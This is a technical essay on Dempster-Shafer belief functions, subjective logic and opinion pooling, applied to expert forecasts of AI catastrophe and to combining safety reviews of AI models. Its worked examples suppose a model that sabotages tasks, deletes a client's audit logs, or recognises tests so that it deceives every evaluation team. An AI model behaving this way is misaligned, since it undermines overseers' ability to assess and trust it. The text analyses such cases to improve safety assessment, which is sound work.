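Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), has proposed using these measures in debates about AI catastrophe. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) argues that uncertainty about such catastrophes comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness, and that a single probability merges questions that policymakers should ask separately.

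In Lohn's example, an observer has seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The observer's belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because only one face is known to have one. The plausibility is 4/6, because all three unseen faces might have stars too. An observer who wants a probability could extrapolate from the three visible faces and say 1/3. Lohn writes the evidence as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty in the outcome, N is certainty in its absence, and I is ignorance. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

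A stated probability can fit more than one triplet. If an expert puts catastrophe at 20%, an analyst could record [0.2, 0.8, 0], as if the expert had no ignorance, or [0.2, 0, 0.8], as if the expert had no evidence against it. Lohn suspects that most experts are less certain of catastrophe than their probabilities suggest. In one forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an exceptional record) put AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and Lohn presumes that their confidence in extinction was much lower.

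An analyst who only partly trusts an expert can discount the expert's triplet. Discounting multiplies the support for and against the claim by the expert's reliability and moves the rest to ignorance. At a reliability of 30%, [0.2, 0.8, 0] becomes [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. Because discounting treats an unreliable expert as uninformative, it would lose the information that a systematically wrong expert provides.

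Lohn asks policymakers to keep requesting probabilities but also to ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome. These two answers determine the triplet, because its three numbers add up to 1. Lohn also works through how to combine two experts' triplets. He acknowledges that experts have more practice with probabilities and may state them more accurately, and he describes both kinds of estimate as attempts to "quantify the unknowable". He mainly hopes the approach will make communication clearer.

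### The 250-fold gap between forecasters

Lohn applies the triplets to a 2024 study by Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute. In it, a group of sceptics put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.001, and a concerned group put it at 0.25. Lohn observes that the concerned group's 0.25 could stand for [0.25, 0.75, 0], which makes catastrophe fairly implausible, or for [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which makes it almost entirely plausible but hardly supported.

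He then shows that the groups could share the same belief in catastrophe. If the sceptics' triplet is [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's is [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], both beliefs are 0.0005. The groups would disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and about how much they don't know.

These examples depend on a formula from a footnote in Lohn, probability = C/(C + N). The formula ignores the size of I, so using it means assuming that the missing evidence would split in the same proportions as the available evidence. That is a reasonable guess for a die with half its faces showing, but for [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] it requires extrapolating from 0.4% of the total.

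Smets uses a different conversion, the pignistic probability, which divides each mass equally among the possibilities in its set. For a yes-or-no claim, this gives C + I/2.

| Triplet | Meaning | C/(C + N) | C + I/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | Lohn's die | 0.333 | 0.417 |
| [0.7, 0, 0.3] | Smets's witness | 1 | 0.85 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | Concerned group, little evidence | 0.25 | 0.499 |
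| [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | Sceptics, shared belief | 0.001 | 0.2505 |
| [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | Concerned group, shared belief | 0.25 | 0.4995 |

With Smets's rule, the last two triplets give probabilities that differ by a factor of two rather than 250. They no longer describe the groups in the study.

Lohn's formula is a recognised conversion, which Cuzzolin lists as the relative belief transform, but it gives poor results when the evidence is one-sided. It converts the testimony of a 70% reliable witness into certainty. It would make A certain that the model is safe and B certain that it isn't, although A reported 0.4 of ignorance and B reported 0.5. Discounting doesn't change the result, because it shrinks C and N by the same proportion, so the expert at 20% stays at 20% however little the analyst trusts them.

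Smets argues for the equal split by requiring that averaging triplets before or after converting them to probabilities give the same result. Suppose A's triplet describes one model, B's describes another, and a coin toss decides which is deployed. The equal split gives the two models probabilities of safety of 0.8 and 0.25, which average 0.525. Averaging the triplets first gives [0.3, 0.25, 0.45], and the equal split again yields 0.525. Lohn's formula gives 0.5 when the probabilities are averaged and 0.545 when the triplets are averaged first. Smets proves that, with two modest further assumptions, only the equal split always meets this requirement.

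The result of the equal split also depends on how somebody lists the possibilities. If a forecaster counts "catastrophe through misuse" and "catastrophe through misalignment" separately, and the ignorance covers both of them and "no catastrophe", two thirds of the ignorance goes to catastrophe instead of half. The triplet that gave 0.499 then gives 0.665. Smets accepts this dependence because the pignistic probability is only for making decisions and does not represent what a person believes. This defence is coherent, but it makes the rule a poor guide to what forecasters meant by numbers they have already given.

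The equal split also makes low probabilities incompatible with much ignorance. Half the ignorance counts towards catastrophe, so a forecaster who gives a probability of 0.001 can assign at most 0.002 to ignorance. To give both groups a belief of 0.0005 and still recover their stated probabilities, an analyst would need [0.0005, 0.9985, 0.001] for the sceptics and [0.0005, 0.5005, 0.499] for the concerned group. This would make the sceptics almost certain that no catastrophe will happen, whereas Lohn's version treats them as half ignorant.

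Lohn's claim that the groups could share a belief therefore still holds under the new rule, but it is a weak claim, because under either conversion an analyst can give both groups any positive belief up to 0.001 and adjust the other two numbers to fit. Lohn acknowledges that the study's qualitative findings suggest the groups' beliefs differed. The concerned participants cited the precedent of more intelligent species driving others to extinction, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow, so the groups probably differed in the support they saw on each side. Asking them Lohn's two extra questions would settle this without a conversion formula.

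### Adding a base rate

Both formulas contain a hidden assumption about what to do with ignorance. Subjective logic, which the computer scientist Audun Jøsang introduced in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, makes the assumption explicit. Its basic unit, an opinion, consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1, and a base rate a, the probability of the claim in the absence of evidence. The first three numbers are the triplet already in use here, with "uncertainty" as the name for ignorance. The projected probability is

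P = b + a × u.

In *Subjective Logic*, Jøsang (2016) gives an example with b = 0.4, d = 0.2, u = 0.4 and a = 0.9, for which the formula yields 0.76. Analysts often set the base rate a to 0.5 for a yes-or-no claim, according to *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026), and the formula then matches Smets's equal split. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) negates a claim by swapping belief and disbelief and replacing a with 1 − a.

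Lohn's formula corresponds to a base rate of C/(C + N), taken from the evidence. In his example of a shared belief, the base rate is 0.001 for the sceptics and 0.25 for the concerned group. The groups' 250-fold disagreement is now in how they treat what they don't know, rather than in their probabilities.

An explicit base rate also makes discounting give sensible results. With a base rate of 1% for catastrophe, the expert's discounted triplet [0.06, 0.24, 0.7] gives 0.06 + 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.067, so discounting moves the expert's 20% towards the base rate. The equal split would have raised it to 41%. But somebody has to choose the base rate, and the choice matters most when evidence is scarce. If A and B both use 0.5 for the claim that the model is safe, their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.25. If they use 0.9, the share of honest models in their original prior, the probabilities become 0.96 and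 0.45.

Jøsang also connects opinions to counts of observations. With r observations for a claim, s against it and a prior weight W, usually 2, the uncertainty is W/(r + s + W). After 300 clean tasks, the opinion that the next task will be clean has a belief of 300/302 ≈ 0.993, no disbelief and an uncertainty of about 0.007. The plausibility of sabotage in the next task is therefore 0.66%, which is also the upper bound from Walley's imprecise beta model when that model's prior weight, also written s, is 2.

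A reviewer with the earlier 50% doubt about test recognition can discount this opinion by half, to [0.497, 0, 0.503].

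## Dempster's rule of combination and where it fails

For the claim that the model is safe, Reviewer A's triplet is [0.6, 0, 0.4] and Reviewer B's is [0, 0.5, 0.5]. Dempster's rule, the original method for combining belief functions, would merge these triplets into one, but it requires independent sources. A and B don't meet this requirement because they read the same transcripts, so we assume for now that they read different ones.

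The rule multiplies each of A's masses by each of B's and gives the product to whatever the two have in common.

| | B: unsafe (0.5) | B: uncommitted (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| A: safe (0.6) | conflict, 0.3 | safe, 0.3 |
| A: uncommitted (0.4) | unsafe, 0.2 | uncommitted, 0.2 |

"Safe" and "unsafe" have nothing in common, so the 0.3 where they meet is conflict. The rule discards it and divides the other products by the remaining 0.7, which gives about [0.429, 0.286, 0.286]. In general, for mass functions m₁ and m₂,

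K = the sum of m₁(X) × m₂(Y) over all pairs of sets X and Y that do not overlap,

m(Z) = (the sum of m₁(X) × m₂(Y) over all pairs whose overlap is exactly Z) / (1 − K).

An analyst can combine several sources in any order and get the same result. Learning a fact for certain is a special case of combination in which the second source puts a mass of 1 on that fact, so the auditor who ruled out the hidden saboteur and moved the masses was using Dempster's rule.

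Shafer uses imaginary witnesses to explain why the conflict is discarded. If we treat A and B as witnesses who are reliable with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, then both are reliable with probability 0.3. But they contradict each other, so they cannot both be reliable. Dividing the probabilities of the three remaining cases by 0.7 makes them add up to 1.

Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, describes the result as a probability of provability, the chance that the evidence proves a claim, given that the pieces of evidence don't contradict each other. Pearl accepts that condition where a contradiction is physically impossible, as in fault diagnosis. But in planning a building project, contradictory constraints may mean that nobody can finish on time, and an analyst isn't justified in assuming otherwise. A safety review resembles fault diagnosis, since the model cannot be both safe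 and unsafe.

Pearl also asks why anyone would want the probability that the evidence proves a claim instead of the probability that the claim is true. An engineer deciding whether to replace a component wants to know how likely it is to be faulty, even if the evidence doesn't prove that it is. The probability of proof is perhaps more useful in safety cases, because the developer is supposed to show that the system is safe, but the decision to release a model still depends on how likely a disaster is.

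Independence is harder to define than the arithmetic. Shafer calls bodies of evidence independent when their uncertainties are distinct. Daniel, in *Several Notes on Belief Combination*, gives the example of a physician who takes two X-rays in one session in case the first is blurred. The second X-ray repeats the first one's evidence, whereas a laboratory test could provide separate evidence for the diagnosis. But similar conclusions don't make sources dependent. A forecast, a postcard and a photograph are three separate pieces of evidence even if they all indicate that Brest was sunny on 1 April 1910.

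### An incident with three explanations

Lotfi Zadeh published the best-known objection to Dempster's rule in 1979, using an example of two doctors who disagree about a diagnosis. The numbers in his example also fit an incident review. Suppose an AI agent has deleted a client's audit logs, and two investigators, A and B, examine separate evidence. They consider three explanations: the agent misunderstood its task, a tool malfunctioned, or the agent committed sabotage.

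| | Misunderstood task | Tool fault | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor A | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Assessor B | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Dempster's rule | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The assessors' masses overlap only on the tool fault, where their product is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The remaining mass is conflict, so K = 0.9999, and dividing 0.0001 by 1 − K gives 1. The rule therefore assigns all belief to an explanation that both assessors considered very unlikely.

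The result is also extremely sensitive to small changes in the assessors' masses. If A moves 0.001 from the misunderstood task to sabotage, the product for sabotage becomes 0.001 × 0.99 = 0.00099, and its combined mass is 0.00099 / 0.00109 ≈ 0.91. If B instead moves 0.001 from sabotage to the misunderstood task, the misunderstood task gets 0.91. If both make these changes, sabotage and the misunderstood task each get about 0.48 and the tool fault gets 0.05. A shift of 0.001 by one assessor can therefore decide whether the report names sabotage as the most likely explanation, and few assessors could say whether they meant 0 or 0.001.

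Bayes' rule gives the same answers as Dempster's rule if the three explanations start out equally likely and each assessor's figures are proportional to how probable that assessor's evidence is under each explanation. A's evidence is impossible if the agent committed sabotage, and B's is impossible if it misunderstood the task, so only the tool fault is left, however improbable it looked. If A concedes 0.001 to sabotage, Bayes' rule also gives sabotage a probability of 0.91. Zadeh's example is therefore no reason to prefer point probabilities to belief functions.

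Rolf Haenni replied to Zadeh in 2005 that the problem lies in the model of the situation, not the rule. A's zero makes sabotage impossible, which is a much stronger claim than that a misunderstanding is 99% likely. Daniel argues that certainty in the tool fault is correct if both assessors are fully reliable and mean what their figures imply, but doubts that people who supply such figures always understand them. In his alternative, applied to the incident, A gives 0.89 to the misunderstood task and 0.01 to the tool fault, and leaves 0.10 uncommitted. B gives 0.80 to sabotage, 0.01 to the tool fault and 0.05 to "sabotage or tool fault", and leaves 0.14 uncommitted. Dempster's rule then gives 0.55 to the misunderstood task, 0.35 to sabotage and 0.013 to the tool fault.

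Dezert and Smarandache (2004), in *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination*, object to such repairs when an analyst makes them only after seeing an awkward result. They accept discounting an unreliable source when there is prior information about its reliability. But A and B may be equally reliable, and someone may still have to decide what to do about the agent. This warning about procedure is fair, but Haenni's main point still holds, because an analyst can ask A whether sabotage is really impossible before combining any evidence.

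A closed-world assumption treats the list of explanations as complete. For cases where the list may be incomplete, *The Nature of the unnormalized Beliefs encountered in the Transferable Belief Model* (Smets, 2013) allows the conflicting mass to stay on the empty set, which contains none of the listed explanations, instead of discarding it. The incident review would then report 0.0001 for the tool fault and 0.9999 for the empty set. After A's concession, it would report 0.00099 for sabotage, 0.0001 for the tool fault and 0.99891 for the empty set. Both results show that the assessors' accounts barely fit together, and the small change in A's opinion no longer causes a large change in the result.

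A large mass on the empty set could mean that the true explanation is missing, perhaps a bug in the logging software, or equally that A or B is wrong. Dezert and Smarandache add that an analyst can always make the list exhaustive by including "something else" as a fourth explanation. This helps only if the assessors give that explanation some support. With their original figures, Dempster's rule still makes the tool fault certain.

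Analysts often reject any result whose conflict, K, is too high. Dezert and Smarandache find no principled place for the limit, and ask why a result with K = 0.6999 should be acceptable if one with K = 0.7001 is not. Zadeh looked for a test that would avoid such a limit. *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (Zadeh 1986) treats the theory as retrieval from a database. *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Zadeh and Ralescu 2013), which also dates from the 1980s, extends this idea. Each source fills one column of a table, entering a set of possibilities in each row. The two sources can be combined only if some table that could have produced their figures has overlapping entries in every row.

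A and B fail this test both before and after A's concession, because "misunderstood task" overlaps with nothing that B supports. But the test is very strict. In Zadeh and Ralescu's own example of evidence that fails it, one source splits its mass 2/3 to 1/3 between two mutually exclusive answers, and the other splits it 1/3 to 2/3. By this standard, two assessors who give definite probabilities can combine them only if the probabilities are identical, in which case there is little need to combine them. Yen (2013) argues in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* that the restriction disappears in a different relational model, which represents masses as conditional distributions.

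Zadeh's example shows that anyone who publishes the output of Dempster's rule should also report K, and that assessors should not enter zeros casually. It does not show that the rule combines its inputs incorrectly.

### Counting the same evidence twice

When two independent sources support the same claim and nothing opposes it, the rule multiplies their uncommitted masses. Shafer traces the idea to George Hooper, a seventeenth-century bishop who worked out how much to believe witnesses who agree. If two witnesses each give the claim a support of 0.6, then 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 remains uncommitted, and their joint support is 0.84. With five such witnesses, the joint support is 1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99.

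If A submits the same triplet twice, the rule also gives 0.84. If five reviewers read A's transcripts, agree with A and each submit [0.6, 0, 0.4], the rule gives 0.99, although nobody has run a new test. The conflict K is 0 in both cases, so the reader gets no warning. This failure is more dangerous for a safety report than Zadeh's, because the output looks like strong agreement and everybody involved may welcome it.

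Shafer defends the rule by saying that it was only ever meant for independent evidence. Careless use of Bayes' rule causes the same problem, and under either theory the user has to notice when evidence is being counted twice. A's credence in sabotage fell from 10% to 0.5% after the 300 clean tests, and applying the same tests again would lower it to about 0.03%.

The repetition can be hard to notice. Suppose two assessors both start with a 10% probability of sabotage, find nothing that bears on it, and report masses of 0.1 for sabotage and 0.9 against. Dempster's rule multiplies these to get 0.01 and 0.81, then normalises to give a 1.2% probability of sabotage, because it counts their shared prior twice. Bayes' rule would leave the probability at 10%, because neither assessor learned anything. Dezert, Tchamova and Han, in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, cite the general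 form of this disagreement as a reason not to regard Dempster's rule as a generalisation of Bayesian inference. To avoid the problem, assessors should report only what their own evidence shows, which here is [0, 0, 1], and the analyst should add the prior once.

For evidence that partly overlaps, Shafer recommends describing the possibilities in enough detail to separate the uncertainties. Suppose two teams test a model with their own scenarios and each arrives at a support of 0.6 for safety. Each figure depends on two things: a 0.75 chance that the model does not recognise tests, which is the same fact for both teams, and a 0.8 chance that the team's own analysis is sound. The evidence supports safety if the model does not recognise tests and at least one analysis is sound, so the joint support is

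0.75 × (1 − 0.2²) = 0.72.

Treating the two figures of 0.6 as independent would have given 0.84. With five such teams, the correct figure is just under 0.75, whereas assuming independence gives 0.99. Adding more teams can never raise the correct figure above 0.75, because the same doubt about test recognition applies to all of them.

The rule can therefore handle shared evidence when analysts know what is shared, but often they don't. *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* treats Dempster's rule as one of a family of rules, each of which assumes a different relation between the sources. Another response is the cautious rule, which counts repeated evidence only once. Double counting remains a serious practical failure because analysts can't detect it from the separate triplets alone.

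### The three prisoners

A different objection applies even when nobody has counted the same evidence twice. Three prisoners, X, Y and Z, are awaiting execution, and the authorities have chosen one of them at random for a pardon. X asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die. The jailer, who never lies, says "Y". How likely is X to get the pardon?

Before the jailer answers, there is a mass of 1/3 on each of three cases:

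- X gets the pardon, and the jailer may name either Y or Z.
- Y gets it, and the jailer must name Z.
- Z gets it, and the jailer must name Y.

The answer "Y" rules out the case where Y is pardoned. Dempster's rule keeps the full masses of the other two cases and rescales them, so X's chance becomes exactly 1/2.

But what the answer shows depends on how the jailer chooses. Let q be the probability that the jailer names Y if X gets the pardon. By Bayes' rule, X's chance is then

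(q/3) / (q/3 + 1/3) = q / (1 + q).

If the jailer chooses at random, q is 1/2 and X's chance stays at 1/3. If q could be anything from 0 to 1, X's chance lies between 0 and 1/2. Dempster's rule gives X a belief and a plausibility of 1/2. *A New Approach to Updating Beliefs* explains that this answer is right only if the jailer names Y whenever possible. The story doesn't include that assumption, so the belief and plausibility do not bound X's probability.

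If the jailer had named Z instead, the rule would again have given X a 1/2 chance of being pardoned, this time by assuming that the jailer names Z whenever possible. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, point out that the two assumptions cannot both hold. X's chance would rise from 1/3 to 1/2 whatever the jailer said, and someone could exploit this. Before the jailer answers, X should be willing to sell for 34 cents a ticket that pays $1 if he is pardoned. Afterwards, he should be willing to buy it back for 49 cents, which loses him 15 cents whether or not he is pardoned. Walley, whose theory forbids such sure losses, criticised Dempster's rule in his 1991 book.

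Defenders can use Shafer's reading of belief as strength of evidence, and *A New Approach to Updating Beliefs* agrees that this reading suits the rule better. This answers the objection about bounds, but not the one about the ticket. Smets's formula converts beliefs to probabilities by dividing any remaining ignorance equally, but none remains after the jailer speaks, so the formula also gives 1/2. Anyone who bets or makes decisions with that number still faces the sure loss.

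Updating a credal set also has a drawback here, because it changes X's chance from a precise 1/3 to a range from 0 to 1/2 after either answer. X therefore knows in advance that any reply will make the chance less precise. Gong and Meng describe a similar case with a fair coin and a fight between a boxer and a wrestler about whom nothing is known. A witness reports only that the coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won. Dempster's rule then gives the boxer a chance of exactly 1/2, and would do the same if the witness had reported the opposite. Updating the credal set leaves the boxer's chance anywhere from 0 to 1, but it also widens the coin's chance of heads from 1/2 to that same range. Gong and Meng conclude that no automatic rule can supply the missing information and that the user has to judge which assumptions are reasonable. Smets's *About Updating* (2013) similarly denies that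 any single updating rule is always right.

The prisoners' problem matters for safety reviews because developers often choose which results to disclose. A clean result is weaker evidence if the developer published the most reassuring of several tests than if it would have published whatever the test showed. Dempster's rule adds an assumption about how the developer chose, which the reviewer never stated. A range from 0 to 1/2 is less convenient, but it prompts the reviewer to ask.

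Some credal sets have no matching belief function, and Pearl argues that some of these represent common states of knowledge. Suppose a reviewer knows that a saboteur would pass an audit with probability 5% and an honest model with probability 99%, but has no idea how common saboteurs are. Pearl shows that no belief function reproduces the resulting bounds. With these figures, the masses would have to sum to 1.02 rather than 1. A published reply, *The validity of Dempster-Shafer belief functions*, accepts the argument on Pearl's assumptions but questions whether a theory of uncertainty must always meet them. Pearl's *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"* calls for extensive experimental and theoretical work before anyone can apply belief functions safely.

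### An assessor with no influence

Dezert, Pei Wang and Albena Tchamova found an example in which the degree of conflict has no effect on the answer. In a version based on the incident, A gives 0.6 to the misunderstood task and 0.4 to "misunderstood task or tool fault". B gives 0.9 to sabotage and 0.05 to "misunderstood task or tool fault", and leaves 0.05 uncommitted. The conflict is 0.9, but after rescaling, Dempster's rule returns A's masses of 0.6 and 0.4 unchanged.

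Almost any figures of this form from B would give the same output. If B had given only 0.05 to sabotage, for example, the conflict would have been 0.05 and the output would not have changed. *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* criticizes the rule's "dictatorial power" for this reason.

The cause is again an exclusion, because A leaves no mass on any set that contains sabotage. B's evidence only separates sabotage from the other two explanations, so it cannot change the result once A has ruled sabotage out. If A instead gives 0.5 to the misunderstood task and leaves 0.1 uncommitted, B's evidence does change the result, and sabotage gets a mass of about 0.47. Haenni's reply therefore works here too.

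Even so, the example shows a weakness that Zadeh's does not. Most people would begin to doubt A after hearing B's evidence, but the rule doesn't account for this unless the analyst has already included A's possible unreliability in the masses. The final masses also don't show whether the assessors largely agreed or contradicted each other. Publishing K would reveal the conflict, and Yager's rule would make it visible in the masses themselves by moving it to ignorance instead of discarding it.

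Dezert and colleagues tried to settle the argument about Zadeh's example with an electrical circuit, the "Z-box", which has three lights and two branches. Each branch represents a doctor, in a version of the example with masses of 0.9 and 0.1. In their circuit-simulation software, one branch sends about 32.5 milliamps through the first light, nothing through the second and 3.6 through the third. The other branch swaps the currents of the first two lights. With both branches on, the currents are about 32.5, 32.5 and 6.9 milliamps, or 45%, 45% and 10% of the total. This matches a plain average of the two doctors' masses, whereas Dempster's rule would have put all the mass on the third light.

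Dezert and colleagues conclude that the rule disagrees with how nature combines the sources. But currents from two branches add up, so a circuit of this kind was bound to produce something close to an average. That does not show that two doctors' opinions should combine in the same way. A different machine would support Dempster's rule. If two devices draw explanations at random, one with A's original probabilities and one with B's, and we keep only the draws on which they agree, every remaining draw will be a tool fault. Choosing the machine amounts to choosing the rule, so the Z-box adds nothing to Zadeh's objection.

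### Independent evaluations of one model

Double counting is the failure most likely to affect claims about frontier models, since several teams often evaluate the same model and their reports often agree. Whether the reports count as independent depends on whether they could be wrong for the same reason, so it is not enough for the teams to have different employers. Daniel gives the example of military experts observing an aircraft. Two who watch from the same hotel terrace share a viewpoint and a method, and perhaps their training. He regards an expert on the terrace and another at a radar station several kilometres away as independent.

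By this standard, METR's agreement that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low is not a second independent source, because METR worked largely from Anthropic's own experiments and private answers. Entering the two verdicts as separate masses would count the experiments twice. METR's review is valuable mainly because METR looked for errors in that evidence, and an analyst could use it to adjust the reliability of Anthropic's claims. Anthropic's reversed verdict on the intrusions it disclosed in July raises a similar problem, because Dempster's rule would treat the correction as a disagreement between two sources.

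Teams that run their own tests produce evidence that is more plausibly independent, but they are all testing the same model. If the model recognises tests in general, it may deceive every team at once, as in the example where the support could never exceed 0.75. The teams may also share a flawed testing tool or a misleading description of the model from its developer. Using different scenarios protects against a mistake in one team's design but does little about these shared problems.

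A team using a different method can raise joint support more than another team using the same one. In the same example, two teams with behavioural tests reached a joint support of 0.72, and a third such team would raise it to only 0.744. Suppose the third team instead studies the model's internals, and its support of 0.6 does not depend on whether the model recognises tests or on anything else the other teams rely on. The joint support is then 1 − 0.28 × 0.4 ≈ 0.89. Few methods are likely to be this independent. A study of internals may use the same test prompts, and records of real use may miss sabotage that nobody could detect.

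Daniel asks anyone who assumes independence to explain the assumption in the documentation, not just assert it. For an AI evaluation, that would mean listing which transcripts, tools, prompts and developer statements each team used, and which assumptions would undermine several results at once if they were false. An analyst could use this list to model the shared doubts separately, as in the calculation that gave 0.72. A reader would also need it to tell whether a combined support of 0.99 comes from five separate investigations or from five people's readings of the same one.

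## Other ways to combine assessors who disagree

When Dempster's rule combined Reviewer A's [0.6, 0, 0.4] with Reviewer B's [0, 0.5, 0.5], it discarded 0.3 of conflict and rescaled the other products, which were 0.3 for "safe", 0.2 for "unsafe" and 0.2 uncommitted. Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, survey rules that treat the conflict differently. Four of them give these results for A and B:

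| Rule | Safe | Unsafe | Uncommitted | Treatment of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.29 | Discards it and rescales the rest |
| Yager's rule | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | Adds it to ignorance |
| Plain averaging | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.45 | Never calculates it |
| Disjunctive rule | 0 | 0 | 1 | Moves it to "safe or unsafe" |

Yager's rule leaves the products for "safe" and "unsafe" unchanged and adds the conflict to the uncommitted mass, which becomes 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The contradiction between A and B therefore leads to a weaker conclusion. Like Dempster's rule, Yager's rule requires independent sources.

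Both rules also give the same ratio of support for "safe" to support for "unsafe", because 0.43 to 0.29 is the same ratio as 0.3 to 0.2. For this reason, Sentz and Ferson think Dempster's rule may be the best choice when the conflict is irrelevant to the decision, such as when someone only needs to know which of several detected targets has the most support. Readers of a safety report usually need to know the amount of support as well. Toshiyuki Inagaki proposed a family of rules that includes both Yager's and Dempster's and has an adjustable parameter, but Sentz and Ferson found no well-justified procedure for setting that parameter.

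With Yager's rule, the result can depend on the order in which reviewers are combined. Suppose a third independent reviewer, C, also submits [0.6, 0, 0.4]. Combining A with B and then adding C gives a belief in safety of 0.6, but combining A with C and then adding B gives 0.42. Yager avoids this by keeping the conflict separate until all the reviewers have been combined, then adding it to ignorance, which gives 0.42 in any order. The rule also becomes less informative as conflicting evidence accumulates. With five independent reviewers like A and five like B, it leaves 0.96 uncommitted.

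Averaging the two reviewers' masses gives "safe" (0.6 + 0)/2 = 0.3, "unsafe" (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25 and ignorance (0.4 + 0.5)/2 = 0.45. Averaging doesn't require independent sources, and averaging five copies of A's triplet gives A's triplet. But five independent reviewers who agree also produce no more support than one. Averaging makes most sense if one of the two reviewers has read the evidence correctly and each is equally likely to be that one. Unequal weights can reflect differences in reliability. The average also doesn't show that the reviewers disagreed, because two reviewers who each submitted [0.3, 0.25, 0.45] would produce the same result as A and B.

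The disjunctive rule still requires independent sources, but it assumes only that at least one of them is reliable, not which one. It gives each product to the union of the two answers instead of their overlap. A never supports "unsafe" and B never supports "safe", so every product goes to "safe or unsafe" and the result keeps no information from either review. The rule does better when there are more possibilities. In the incident with three explanations, where A gave 0.99 to a misunderstood task and B gave 0.99 to sabotage, it puts 0.98 on "misunderstood task or sabotage". Yager's rule puts 0.9999 on ignorance, and averaging gives each of the two main explanations 0.495.

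### Discounting before combining

Discounting both assessors by 10% also repairs that incident. A's masses become 0.891 for the misunderstood task and 0.009 for the tool fault, with 0.1 uncommitted, and B's become 0.891 for sabotage and 0.009 for the tool fault, with 0.1 uncommitted. Dempster's rule then multiplies them:

- Misunderstood task: 0.891 × 0.1 = 0.0891
- Sabotage: 0.1 × 0.891 = 0.0891
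- Tool fault: 0.009 × 0.009 + 2 × 0.009 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0019
- Uncommitted: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

These add up to about 0.19, and the other 0.81 is conflict. Dividing by 0.19 gives about 0.47 to each main explanation, 0.01 to the tool fault and 0.05 to ignorance.

If both assessors get the same discount, its size hardly matters. A 1% discount gives each main explanation 0.49. But if the analyst discounts A by 10% and B by 20%, the misunderstood task gets 0.64 and sabotage 0.28. The result no longer depends on whether an assessor wrote 0 or 0.001, but it does depend on how reliable the analyst thinks each assessor is. The analyst can at least look for evidence of reliability, such as an assessor's record on earlier incidents. Without that evidence, equal discounts are also an assumption, and the analyst should say so.

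### When two low estimates combine into a lower one

Lohn works through an example in which two hypothetical experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 15% and 20%. If neither assigns any mass to ignorance, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The mass for agreement on catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and the mass for agreement on no catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The remaining 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule assigns the conflict to ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule discards it and divides the other two masses by their sum, 0.71, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0].

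0.042 is far below both 15% and 20% because Dempster's rule in effect treats each expert as having started at 50% and found evidence that lowered the probability. Two independent pieces of evidence against a catastrophe should together lower it further than either does alone.

For point probabilities, this calculation is multiplicative pooling. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, show that it suits experts who rely on separate private information, but that the analyst must also correct for the prior they share. For a yes-or-no claim, the corrected formula is

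combined odds = (first expert's odds × second expert's odds) / prior odds.

The experts' estimates of 15% and 20% correspond to odds of 3/17 and 1/4. With a prior of 50%, the combined odds are 3/68, or a probability of 4.2%. With a prior of 10%, the combined probability is 28%, which is higher than either expert's estimate. With a prior of 1%, it is 81%, because both experts must have found strong evidence of danger to move so far from 1%. The combined probability is lower than both estimates only if the prior was above 20%, so 4.2% is the wrong figure for anyone who thinks such catastrophes are unlikely before looking at the evidence.

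The result also depends on what the experts mean by the remaining 85% and 80%. If they mean ignorance, their triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8], and either rule gives a belief in catastrophe of 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.32. If the analyst starts from the triplets without ignorance and treats each expert as 30% reliable, Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.078 and Yager's gives 0.076. In Lohn's example, the choice of triplets matters much more than the choice between the two rules.

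### Assessors who share their evidence

If the two experts have read the same articles, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which takes a geometric average. With equal weights, an analyst multiplies the experts' probabilities for each outcome, takes the square root and rescales the results so they add up to 1. The estimates of 15% and 20% then give 17.4%. Two experts who both say 15% stay at 15%, which makes sense if they have interpreted the same evidence in the same way.

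Logarithmic pooling is also externally Bayesian, which means that pooling and then updating on new evidence gives the same answer as updating and then pooling. Reviewers A and B had credences in sabotage of 0.5% and 5.5%. Suppose both then see a log that is 20 times as probable if the model is a saboteur as if it is honest. If an analyst pools first, the pooled credence is 1.7%, and the log raises it to 25%. If A and B update first, their credences rise to 9% and 54%, and pooling these also gives 25%. Plain averaging gives 38% if the analyst averages first, but 31% if the reviewers update first.

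Lohn mistakenly describes external Bayesianity as meaning that the order of combining experts doesn't matter. Logarithmic pooling lacks this other property when an analyst adds experts one at a time and weights each new expert equally with the existing pool, because the last expert added always gets half the weight.

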